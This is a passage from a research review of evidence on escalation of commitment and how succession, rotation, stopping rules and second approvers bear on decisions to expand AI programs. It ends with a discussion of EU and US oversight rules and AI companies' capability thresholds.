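| Who authorised the spending | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
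|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the employees who had authorised the spending continued, compared with 45% of the successors, so a new decision-maker made little difference. Successors were less likely to continue only when compared with employees who had heard their own judgement praised. Employees who had heard their judgement criticised were the least likely to continue, although they had the most to justify according to self-justification theory.

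The employees only imagined having authorised the money, and the researchers changed the wording of the options along with the feedback. Employees in the praised group could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those in the criticised group had to accept a loss of $60,000. Prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when options are described as losses, but the employees who imagined having authorised the spending gambled less. If overseers of AI programs respond the same way, an agency that has plainly told its director that the original plan was flawed may gain little by also replacing the director.

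Replacing a decision-maker in response to bad news can backfire. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending at an organisation that tried to reduce escalation. Closer monitoring and a change of lender both helped reduce it. But some lenders resisted lowering struggling borrowers' ratings because they wanted to avoid intervention, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

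An AI program could have the same problem. Suppose an agency replaces the director of any program with a reported error rate above 10%. A director whose program has an error rate of 11% then has a reason to count doubtful answers as correct, and if the director does so, the agency never learns that the rule should have applied. Replacing directors on a fixed date would not create this incentive, because nothing they report could delay their replacement.

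A successor who inherits the chatbot and approves another round of spending can also become committed, because they then have a decision of their own to defend. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested changes of responsibility in two experiments. The results were mixed, and the first experiment found no evidence that any effect was stable over time. An organisation should not assume that one change of overseer will protect it through several rounds of expansion.

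### Successors who identify with their predecessor

In most experiments the successor is a stranger to the person who made the first choice, but in organisations the successor is often a colleague, a friend or a former deputy. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, argued that people who feel connected to a predecessor experience that person's failure partly as their own, and so try to justify a decision they did not make. Their example is Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a president of his own party, and had increased it to 537,000 near the end of his time in office.

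Three experiments tested the idea. In the first, 55 students read about a young man who had put $5 million into a company division that then did badly. The students had to split another $10 million between that division and a second one. Those asked to imagine the man's thoughts and feelings gave his division more than those asked to stay objective.

Investment might have differed because the instruction to be objective lowered it, not because empathy raised it, so the next experiment left out that instruction. The researchers showed 54 students a photograph of a man and asked them to describe a day in his life, telling only half of them to see the day through his eyes. The students then learned that he had hired someone who performed poorly, and they set that employee's pay rise and extra holiday. Those who had taken the man's perspective were more generous.

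In the last experiment, 33 economics students wrote about working either with other people or alone, and then made the investment decision from the first experiment. They knew nothing about the predecessor. Those who had written about working with others still gave the failing division more than those who had written about working alone, and they reported feeling worse about themselves after reading about its failure.

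The differences were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.96 standard deviations, but the experiments were too small to measure them well. The first result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 1.1 standard deviations. The first two results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 in each), and small studies with such results tend to overestimate effects. None of the experiments included people who had made the first choice, so they cannot show whether connected successors escalate as much as the people they replace.

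Even a modest effect would matter to an organisation choosing a successor. If an agency promotes the deputy who helped launch its chatbot, the next decision may be no more detached than the last. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders, but an outsider could still show the preference effect that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found. An outsider hired for their enthusiasm about AI might be as committed as the deputy.

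### Separate approval from the start

An organisation that names a separate approver at the start can choose someone suitable before anyone knows how the program will turn out. But everyone who writes a forecast for the program will then know that someone else will make the next decision. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment by Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft on how this knowledge affects forecasts.

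The 84 business students worked in groups of three over a computer network for seven rounds. In each round, two subordinates proposed projects to a superior, who could fund only one. Projects cost between 70 and 90 experimental dollars and brought in between 90 and 110. Each subordinate had private information about the likely cost and could understate it to the superior. Halfway through the round, everyone learned the actual cost, and a superior decided whether to keep funding the project. Half of the subordinates knew from the start that the same superior would make this decision, and half knew that a different one would.

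Subordinates who expected a new superior understated their costs by an average of 5.22, compared with 3.66 for those who expected the same one. The gap appeared in all seven rounds. A project with average costs and revenue would earn a profit of 20, so the understatements were about 26% and 18% of that profit.

Brüggen and Luft attribute the difference to what a subordinate can gain from a reputation for honesty. A superior who received an accurate first estimate may be more willing to provide money later. If a new, sceptical superior will make the later decision, that money is less certain, so the subordinate concentrates on getting the initial funding. The new superiors were more sceptical about projects that had overrun, which is the purpose of the remedy. But they also faced larger overruns, and an organisation benefits only if their scepticism saves more than the worse estimates cost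 it.

Something similar could happen with an AI program. A supplier that expects a tough new board to review its chatbot next year may promise more accuracy this year, since the first contract is the only one it can count on. The agency could record the promise and tie later payments to it, although Brüggen and Luft did not test this.

Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found a situation in which it was better to keep the same person. In several studies, they presented a project from the beginning as a set of real options, in which an early investment buys the right to invest more later, depending on how an important event turns out. People who had assessed the project in this form saw bad news about the event as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Involvement in the first decision usually makes people more likely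 to continue, but in these studies it made them less likely to do so.

The $0.3 million trial of the chatbot is a plan of this kind. An official who agreed to release the $3 million only if the new model passed already knows that a failed trial means withholding the money. A newcomer who sees only a disappointing test report may be easier to persuade that the failure was only a setback. However, giving more weight to one event reduces mistakes only if the event reliably indicates the project's prospects. A good model can fail a small trial by bad luck, and an official who gives the result a lot of weight would then stop too early.

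Many organisations leave the decision with the manager but appoint an independent reviewer. The reviewer's instructions matter. *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?* (Loh, Coyte and Cheng, 2019) describes a 2004 experiment by Kadous and Sedor in which consultants recognised a project's problems better when asked to judge whether it should continue. Loh and colleagues then tested whether the reviewer should come from inside or outside the organisation.

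In one study, 160 postgraduate accounting students reviewed a project to develop a graphics processor. The project was late, its expected return had fallen well short of the original forecast, and another investment offered more, but the project's manager had decided to continue. Half of the students played an employee from elsewhere in the company, and half played an outside consultant. Some only had to check that the manager had followed procedure, while the others also had to report any concerns to top management. Later, all of them could ask for a meeting with top management.

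| Reviewer and task | Agreement with the manager (1 to 10) | Willingness to ask for a meeting (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, check procedure only | 3.33 | 6.39 |
| Employee, also report concerns | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Outside consultant, check procedure only | 3.56 | 6.08 |
| Outside consultant, also report concerns | 3.84 | 6.03 |

The instruction to report concerns made employees more sympathetic to the manager and less willing to raise the matter, but it hardly affected outside consultants. Loh and colleagues suggest that the instruction reminded employees that their report could harm coworkers. Employees rated loyalty to the project team as a stronger influence on their decision than consultants did, which supports this explanation.

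These averages leave out 56 of the 160 students, nearly all because they misidentified their role or task. When the researchers included everyone, the difference in how employees and consultants responded to the instruction was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07 for the meeting and 0.13 for agreement with the manager). Employees who had to report concerns were still fairly willing to ask for a meeting. The experiment is a reason to prefer an outside reviewer when the choice is otherwise close, but an internal reviewer is probably better than none.

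### Scheduled rotation

The best evidence for scheduled rotation comes from a multinational bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used the bank's internal records on 100 loan officers and the 1,248 firms they dealt with. An officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5. The bank recommended that an officer keep a firm for no more than three years. Officers could therefore see a handover coming, and its date depended on when they had taken on the firm rather than on how the firm was doing.

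The researchers compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. Over an officer's first two years with a firm, the ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and worse at predicting default. Both trends reversed during the third year. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

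Some checks suggest that the prospect of a handover caused this change. Ratings also improved where the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the arrival of a new officer cannot explain the change. Computer-generated ratings based on firms' accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern, so the firms had probably not become easier to judge.

Towards the end of the third year, the bank's lending also responded more to officers' ratings, and it rose on average. More honest reporting of bad news therefore did not reduce lending overall, and it may have made the bank more willing to lend by helping it tell good borrowers from bad ones. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) reports the same main results.

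Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. When a successor exposed the bad news, the harm to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors' careers did not suffer if they downgraded a firm in the first six months after taking over. Downgrades were ten times as likely in the third year as after a handover, so officers mostly reported the bad news before a successor could.

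Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which a bank judges an officer both by how a loan turns out and by whether the officer notices trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of officers are able. Able officers' loans go bad 30% of the time and other officers' loans 70% of the time. When a loan does go bad, able officers notice 65% of the time and others 35%. If the bank expects officers to report whatever they notice, the chance that an officer who reports a bad loan is able is

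(0.3 × 0.65) ÷ (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 44%.

If no handover is planned, an officer who says nothing looks like one whose loan is fine, and the bank estimates a 52% chance that the officer is competent. So hiding bad news is better for the officer's reputation than reporting it. Now suppose a successor will take over and has a 50% chance of finding the problem.

| What happens | Chance that the officer is able, in the bank's view |
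|---|---|
| The officer reports the problem | 44% |
| The officer says nothing and the successor finds it | 19% |
| The officer says nothing and the successor reports no problem | 59% |

Saying nothing now leaves the officer with an average of

0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 59% = 39%,

which is worse than the 44% from reporting. With these figures, the officer reports the problem if the successor has more than about a 31% chance of finding it. Below that, the officer is better off hiding it, even with a handover on the calendar.

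Officers' ratings were least reliable in the middle of a posting because, in the second year, officers could still hope that a firm would recover before anyone noticed its trouble. If directors of AI programs behave the same way, an agency that rotates them every three years should be most suspicious of a favourable report when the next handover is far off.

The pattern fits the career explanation better than self-justification, because a handover changes what an officer's employer will find out but not what the officer has done. Rotation also had no effect on the reporting of the oldest quarter of officers. Their reputations were presumably settled, so Kanodia and colleagues' model would predict this result. Guenzel found no such difference between younger and older chief executives. Rotation may therefore improve the reports an overseer receives from middle managers more than it changes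 how the overseer decides.

The threat of exposure works in an AI program only if a successor can find the old problems. Someone who inherits the chatbot's logs, complaints and test results could do so. It would be much harder if the supplier held the logs, or if the agency had since replaced the model and nobody could reproduce its mistakes.

### What rotation costs

People who know when they will leave also have less reason to care what happens afterwards. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2014), in *Soft Information And The Cost Of Job Rotation*, studied this at a large state-owned bank in India that moved its loan officers after about three years. Their data cover 45,592 crop loans by 51 officers. The loans ran for one year, so a loan an officer made in the last six months of a posting fell due under the successor.

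Officers who had served at least two and a half years could expect to leave soon, and the loans they made in their final six months defaulted more often than their earlier ones. Among officers who left before then, loans from the final six months defaulted less often than earlier ones. Both groups had successors, so the successors' inexperience is unlikely to have caused the higher default rate in the first group. Bhowal and colleagues estimate in their paper's summary that rotation increased the probability of default by 7.5%, but the main text gives 10.7%.

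The researchers trace the cost to shared responsibility. The outgoing officer chooses the borrower and the incoming one collects the repayments, so neither receives all of the credit or blame. The borrowers were small farmers with few written records, and a successor could not tell whether the first officer had checked them carefully. Successors were less willing to lend again to a predecessor's borrowers than to their own, which suggests that they expected carelessness, and they may have refused some good customers.

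In Argentina, successors could compare a firm's rating with its accounts and with other banks' ratings. Together, the two studies suggest that rotation works best when successors can verify what they inherit, though the banks also differed in their customers, their loans and how they rewarded staff. A new director of an AI program can easily check its accuracy on a fixed set of questions, but knowledge of which answers the staff routinely correct without recording it may leave with the previous director.

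The Indian result also suggests that an agency should be wary of an expansion that a director approves shortly before leaving, because someone else will be in charge when the results arrive. Having the successor sign the approval too may not help, since it would divide the responsibility again. The agency could postpone the decision until after the handover if waiting would do little harm.

### When a successor is wrong to stop

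Most tests of these remedies count less reinvestment as an improvement. In a research proposal described on the website of DFG, Germany's main public research funder, Stefan Schulz-Hardt warns that remedies for escalation may lead people to abandon projects that would have succeeded after early setbacks. This had already happened in the card-game experiments, where players who took over from the computer were more likely to quit too early.

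Suppose 100 programs have bad early results and, by the forward-looking test, 40 of them should stop. The original overseers stop 20 of those 40 and none of the others. Successors stop 36 of the 40, but also 24 of the 60 that should continue. Replacing the overseers therefore cuts the number of programs wrongly continued from 20 to 4 but raises the total number of mistakes from 20 to 28. It is worthwhile only if wrongly continuing a program does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly stopping one.

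A successor may also have motives unrelated to the program's prospects. Stopping a predecessor's program can free money for the successor's own plans, please voters who disliked it, or make the predecessor look wasteful. Mayor Mamdani had some of these motives when he closed MyCity's chatbot. The closure may still have been right, but a new mayor's order is not evidence that it was.

To find out whether successors judge better, researchers have to compare the successors' decisions with what happened later. Hertzberg and colleagues did this for loan officers' ratings and found that, around a handover, the ratings of outgoing and incoming officers predicted default equally well. The new officers therefore do not appear to have invented bad news to make themselves look good. A similar check for the California banks would compare the loans that new executives wrote off with what the borrowers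 eventually repaid.

A decision to stop an AI program is harder to check than a decision to continue it, because nobody sees how the stopped program would have performed. Researchers could get some evidence from agencies that use the same system. If some replaced their director and stopped the program while others kept both, the later results of the agencies that continued would suggest what the agencies that stopped had given up or avoided.

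### How well the evidence supports each arrangement

| Arrangement | What the evidence supports | Strength | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Recognising losses sooner | Moderate | The successor did not favour the program, and a bad report does not trigger the change |
| Separate approval | A more sceptical second decision | Weak to moderate | First forecasts stay on record, and the approver or reviewer comes from outside |
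| Scheduled rotation | More honest reports before a handover | Strong at one bank, untested for AI programs | Successors can check the record, and careers depend on what they find |

The evidence for succession comes from real organisations, but most of it doesn't show whether new executives have better judgement or simply want a fresh start. It supports reviewing a struggling program when its overseer leaves, but gives much less support to removing an overseer in order to get that review, especially if the overseer has already accepted that the first plan was flawed.

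Separate approval has the weakest support as a standalone remedy, because it made first forecasts worse in the experiment that tested it most directly. It is more promising where an organisation can check those forecasts independently. Boulding and colleagues' results suggest leaving the decision with the first approver if that person agreed in advance on the event that would decide the program's future.

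Scheduled rotation has the strongest evidence of the three arrangements, but for a narrower benefit than the other two are meant to provide. It made officers report bad news, and the bank acted on their reports. Better reports from a rotating director would do little to change the decision of an overseer who already has honest results and keeps expanding a failing AI program.

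## Tests of other ways to reduce escalation

An organisation can try to change how an overseer decides instead of replacing that person. It can judge overseers on their reasoning, agree in advance when to stop, make them compare alternatives, or ask a second person to approve their decisions. Most tests of these remedies took place in the laboratory, with projects that were plainly failing.

### Judging people on how they decide

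Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, compared several techniques for making people respond to bad news, including two kinds of accountability. Some participants expected to be evaluated on how they had reached their decisions (process accountability), and others on how their first investment had turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability reduced further spending on a failing project, while outcome accountability tended to increase it.

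The career explanation could account for this difference. People judged on results need the project to recover, so another round of spending may look like their only option, whereas people judged on their reasoning can stop the project and still get a good evaluation.

But later experiments have not reproduced this result. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated the experiment with materials and a procedure as close as possible to the original. Neither kind of accountability had an effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger emphasis on accountability than Simonson and Staw had used, and again found no effect. These two null results are a good reason not to rely on the original finding, though they do not rule out a small effect. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt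 (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, ran two experiments on loss aversion and also found no effect of either kind of accountability.

A smaller study, *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, seems to support process accountability. Moser, Wolff and Soucek asked students to mentor a trainee at a chemical company. Over eight stages the students received mostly bad reports about him, and after each one they could keep, dismiss or transfer him. One group read that a committee had chosen the trainee. Two groups read that they had chosen him themselves, and one of these also expected to explain its decisions to a panel of experts. Among the 76 students in the analysis, those who read that they had chosen the trainee and expected no panel kept him longest.

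The evidence that accountability caused the difference is weak. The main test checked whether persistence rose in order across the three groups, with the accountable group in the middle. The middle of three evenly spaced groups has little influence on the slope of a trend. The estimated slope was 0.39, exactly half of the 0.78 difference between the two groups not held accountable, so it mostly reflects the effect of having chosen the trainee. Moser and colleagues have better evidence about what students read. Among students who had chosen the trainee, those who expected the panel were less likely to favour positive reports, though mainly in the early stages.

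### Stopping rules and spending limits

A stopping rule is a result, date or spending limit, set in advance, at which an overseer pauses or ends a program. Simonson and Staw tested a version in which people set minimum targets and agreed to change course if the project missed them. This was one of their three most effective techniques, and no replication of that part of the study has contradicted this result.

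*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, describes a 1997 study by Boulding and co-authors that tested five procedures on decisions about failing new products. Better information did not reduce escalation, because managers distorted it to justify continuing. The most effective procedures relied less on managers' reading of the information. They included using a stopping rule that the researchers had set beforehand and separating the first decision from the later one. The researchers also tested a rule that managers wrote for themselves, but Pala and colleagues do not list it among the most effective procedures.

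A rule that leaves no room for interpretation can keep people from responding to good news. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes an experiment from 2007 in which people answered knowledge questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback, and others planned to think about how the strategy had been going. After a poor overall score, the first group switched even if their recent answers had been improving, while the second group was less willing to switch when they saw an improvement. The researchers made up all the feedback, so the experiment can't show which group judged its strategy correctly. But if a program had recovered just before the deadline, an overseer with a fixed rule would make the mistake of ignoring the recovery.

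Spending limits can cause premature stopping in another way. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, studied how people track spending against a budget, and found that they sometimes quit when further spending would have been worthwhile. Suppose the benefits agency limits repairs to its chatbot to $1 million and has spent all of it. Another $0.2 million would certainly fix the remaining fault and save $0.5 million. If the agency obeys the limit, it loses

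$0.5 million − $0.2 million = $0.3 million.

A budget has this effect because it counts money the agency has already spent, which brings sunk costs back into the decision as a reason to stop. Heath was also one of the few early escalation researchers to use decisions with real consequences, so this evidence deserves more weight than another study of hypothetical decisions would. A limit can still be useful if an overseer would otherwise never stop, and it does less harm if reaching it triggers a review instead of an automatic closure.

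### Making the alternatives explicit

Someone who considers only whether to continue a program may forget what else the money could be used for. According to Pala and colleagues, two studies from 1986 found that people invested less in a failing project when the researchers offered them other strategies. A 1997 study by Boulding and co-authors points the other way. The information it tested included the opportunity cost of continuing, which is what the same money could earn elsewhere. Simonson and Staw asked people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of every option before deciding, but this was not among the techniques that worked.

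Pala and colleagues tried to help people understand why a project was failing. Students played a long-serving board member of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy. After receiving bad news about the strategy, they could invest up to €1 million more in it. Some students received a list of important factors in the business, some received a diagram of how those factors affected one another, and the rest received neither. The results cover 116 of the 168 students who took part.

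| Aid | Students | Average further investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | 47 | €489,000 |
| Diagram | 31 | €433,000 |

Students with the diagram invested about 0.54 standard deviations less than students with no aid. The difference between the diagram and the list could easily be due to chance, so the diagram's cause-and-effect arrows may have added nothing. The overall comparison of the three groups was just short of significance by the usual standard (p = 0.061). Students with an aid also had more to read, and any interruption might have made them more hesitant.

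### Making failure less threatening

Self-affirmation means reminding people of something they value or do well, so that a particular failure threatens them less. If escalation comes from self-justification, people who already feel competent should find it easier to admit a mistake. In a test of a related technique, Simonson and Staw tried to reduce participants' concern about justifying themselves, and these participants put less into the failing project.

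The type of reassurance probably matters. In Barton and colleagues' experiment, employees who heard praise for their original decision were more likely to continue than those who heard criticism, although the two groups' options were also worded differently. Praise for the failing decision may have given them more reason to stand by it. An agency that wants to reassure the director of its chatbot would probably do better to praise something unrelated to the chatbot.

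### Adding a second approver

An organisation can keep the first decision-maker but require someone else to agree. Assigning a devil's advocate to argue against a project is a weak form of this. Pala and colleagues report that a 1988 experiment gave it only marginal support. An outside consultant is another option, and Loh and colleagues' experiment gave some reason to prefer one to an internal reviewer. But neither a devil's advocate nor a consultant can usually block the decision.

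Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied second approvers who could refuse a loan. A large European bank received 76,372 mortgage applications between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could approve most applications alone. The other 8,512 were riskier, according to the borrower's rating or the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and needed a risk manager's approval. Risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. They had also informally committed to accepting a certain share of applications, which kept them from refusing everything.

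The table compares loans on either side of the bank's thresholds. In each row, the loans that a risk manager checked were riskier on paper.

| Loans compared | Default rate, loan officer alone | Default rate, risk manager also approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings 3–4, below and above 100% of the property's value | 5.26% | 1.77% |
| 90–100% of the property's value, rating 5 and the slightly worse rating 6 | 4.36% | 2.54% |

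In May 2009 the bank began requiring a risk manager's approval for more types of loan. Defaults fell sharply among those types but not among the others. Berg estimates that involving risk managers cut default rates by more than half. Loan officers could have altered an application to avoid the check, so Berg repeated the analysis with the figures they had first entered and got similar results.

Default rates leave out the good borrowers whom risk managers turned away. Suppose that 1,000 applications include 50 that would default. Risk managers reject 200, about the share they rejected at this bank, and the default rate among the other 800 falls from 5% to 2.5%, or 20 loans. They have then refused 30 bad loans and 170 good ones. The check is worthwhile if a default costs the bank more than

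170 ÷ 30 ≈ 5.7 times

what it earns on a good loan. That may well be true of mortgages, but it would not be true of every program.

The risk managers must have been able to tell good loans from bad ones, because rejecting 200 applications at random would have left the default rate at 5%. However, they were judging new loans, and neither they nor the loan officers had an earlier decision to defend. The study is strong evidence that two people with opposing incentives screen proposals better than one, but it does not show that a second approver would stop a program that was already failing.

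### Why fewer failing projects may not mean better judgement

In the proposal on the DFG website, Schulz-Hardt warns about abandoning good projects and objects to how researchers have tested remedies. Earlier studies all used projects that people ought to abandon, and researchers counted a remedy as effective if people reinvested less or stopped sooner. A remedy that only made people more averse to risk would also count as effective.

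Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of case apart, separates judgement from caution. Suppose an overseer forms an impression of how badly each program is doing. Impressions of programs that should stop follow one bell curve, and impressions of programs that should continue follow another, with the same spread but a lower centre. The overseer stops every program that seems worse than some threshold. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

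d′ = z(share of bad programs stopped) − z(share of good programs stopped).

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. An overseer who becomes more cautious lowers the threshold and makes more correct stops and more wrong ones, but d′ stays the same. An overseer who cannot tell the programs apart at all has a d′ of zero.

Take 100 programs, of which 60 should stop. Without a remedy, overseers stop 30 of the 60 and wrongly stop 4 of the other 40, so

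d′ = z(50%) − z(10%) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28.

With the remedy, they stop 45 of the 60 and wrongly stop 16 of the 40, so

d′ = z(75%) − z(40%) = 0.674 + 0.253 ≈ 0.93.

The last column below shows what would have happened if the overseers had kept their original ability and only become cautious enough to stop the same 45 bad programs.

| | No remedy | Remedy | More caution, same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
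| Bad programs stopped, of 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Good programs stopped, of 40 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Total mistakes | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.28 |

A researcher who studied only failing programs would report the first row, where correct stops rise by half, and recommend the remedy. The remedy slightly reduces total mistakes, because most of these programs should be stopped. But it makes overseers worse at distinguishing bad programs from good ones, and telling overseers to be more careful would have worked better. If only 20 of the 100 programs should be stopped, the remedy would end 5 more bad programs and 24 more good ones.

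### Tests that included good prospects

A few experiments have given people both good and bad prospects. Doerflinger and colleagues tested a plan to think harder when things went wrong. In their first experiment, 83 people did Staw's investment task, and some first wrote down the sentence "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" Those who wrote it and then received bad news invested 0.59 standard deviations less in their chosen division than everyone else. That would usually count as a success, but the plan's effect was not reliably different after good news and after bad news (p = 0.57), and the researchers accept that it may have reduced investment in both cases.

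Their next experiment used an early version of the card game described above, with real money. The 63 students planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly when a hand looked unfavourable, and then played 40 hands. Those who had planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely. According to the published estimates, they were more likely to keep betting when their chance of losing was below about 76%, and less likely when it was above. The last bet in the game stops being worthwhile at a 74% chance of losing, so the plan seems to have moved those bets in the right direction on both sides of that threshold. A general increase in caution would have reduced betting on both sides.

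It is less clear how much the plan to deliberate again improves on having no plan, because planning to decide quickly may have made the comparison group play worse than usual. A third experiment, with 102 people, added a group with no plan. People who planned to deliberate again followed the odds more closely than those who planned to decide quickly, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the group with no plan fell between the two. Doerflinger and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which groups played city councillors deciding whether to keep funding a new kindergarten. Groups that had planned to judge the project as neutral observers escalated less, but this study did not use the card game's known odds.

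The later card-game study, *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, shows that a remedy can reduce escalation without improving decisions. In its third experiment, 80 people played for the same payments, but some saw the outcomes described as gains and others as losses from a starting balance. Those who saw gains bet less on bad hands, but also less on good ones, and their choices were worth no more on average. A test with only bad hands would have made the gain wording seem to improve decisions. By contrast, people who were better with numbers made more valuable choices without betting more or less often overall.

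### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give participants programs that all had bad early results, only some of which were worth continuing. The researchers would need to know each program's true prospects, as they do in the card game, and pay participants according to their decisions. Every participant would launch some programs and inherit others. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to process accountability, a stopping rule, a spending limit, a list of alternatives, self-affirmation, a second approver or no remedy.

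Another group should receive only an instruction to be cautious. A remedy would not be worth the extra effort if it led to no more correct stops than this instruction did for the same number of wrong stops. The researchers should also vary the share of programs worth continuing, because a remedy that helps when most programs are bad can do harm when most are good.

With 100 decisions in each group, the 0.35 drop in d′ in the worked example could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent decisions per group. That means 55 people per group making 20 decisions each, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Participants could be managers reading realistic files on AI programs, but the researchers would then have to build each program's true prospects into its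 file.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how convincingly researchers have shown that they improve decisions, which is a stricter standard than reducing investment.

| Rank | Remedy | Tested on good prospects too? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second approver with opposing incentives | Yes, on new mortgages | Strong at one bank, but not for programs already running |
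| 2 | Plan to deliberate | Yes, in a card game | Moderate for a small improvement |
| 3 | Stopping rule or minimum targets | Hardly | Moderate for stopping sooner, weak for better judgement |
| 4 | Outside consultant | No | Weak to moderate |
| 5 | Explicit alternatives or a decision aid | No | Weak and mixed |
| 6 | Self-affirmation or a less threatening failure | No | Weak, and the wrong kind of praise may backfire |
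| 7 | Process accountability | No | Very weak since the failed replication |

Spending limits are a kind of stopping rule, but a riskier one, because Heath found evidence that they can lead people to stop too early. Stopping rules rank third because an overseer who needs a remedy usually does not yet know whether the program is failing for good. They would probably rank first if the only goal were to make overseers stop programs that were certainly failing, because researchers have tested them on that decision.

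## What the evidence implies for approving AI expansions

As of December 2026, several laws, company policies and pilot agreements resemble the remedies that researchers have tested. Nobody has tested these arrangements on expansion decisions, so judging them by evidence from banks and laboratories is an inference, as is every recommendation that follows.

### Legal duties to oversee and stop AI systems

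The European Union's AI Act comes close to a legal stopping rule. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and halt them. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

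These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A chatbot that only gives general information about benefits would probably fall outside both groups.

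The duty to suspend, once it applies, will have been set in advance by someone other than the overseer, a strength it shares with the stopping rule that worked in Boulding and co-authors' 1997 study. But the organisation using the system will still have to decide whether it has reason to see a danger, and people who made the original choice tend to rate critical reports lower. An agency could limit the effect of this bias by writing down beforehand how many wrongly refused claims would make it suspend the system. The duty also covers only danger, so a harmless system that saves nothing could keep expanding.

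Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on automated outputs. Awareness alone may not help much, since people in Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's experiments could not fully ignore advice even when they knew the experts were manipulating them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule adds a second approver for individual outputs but not for the program as a whole.

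The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing a 2024 memorandum. The new memorandum covers high-impact AI, meaning systems whose outputs are a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and trained human overseers. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

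This rule stops programs that lack safeguards, which are not always the ones that are failing. An agency could complete every assessment and keep a system that rarely helps anyone, or it might have to switch off a useful system because its paperwork was late. The waiver is another weakness, because the memorandum also makes the chief AI officer, who grants it, responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The risk managers in Berg's study had the opposite incentive to the loan officers they checked. For a similar check, an agency would probably do better to assign waiver decisions to someone who gains nothing from the system's expansion, such as the head of its civil rights office.

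### Capability thresholds in AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced models have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research. When the company defined it in October 2024, the test was whether one year would bring as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year. Meeting the threshold therefore meant growth of

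35 × 35 ≈ 1,200-fold

in a single year.

A model that reaches this threshold may be improving faster than the company can make it safe, but it has not failed. Expanding its use would be escalation of commitment only if the company did so despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and the expected benefits did not justify the risk.

Judging whether a company has met such a threshold is difficult. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended larger surveys and other measures that would give earlier warning.

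In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

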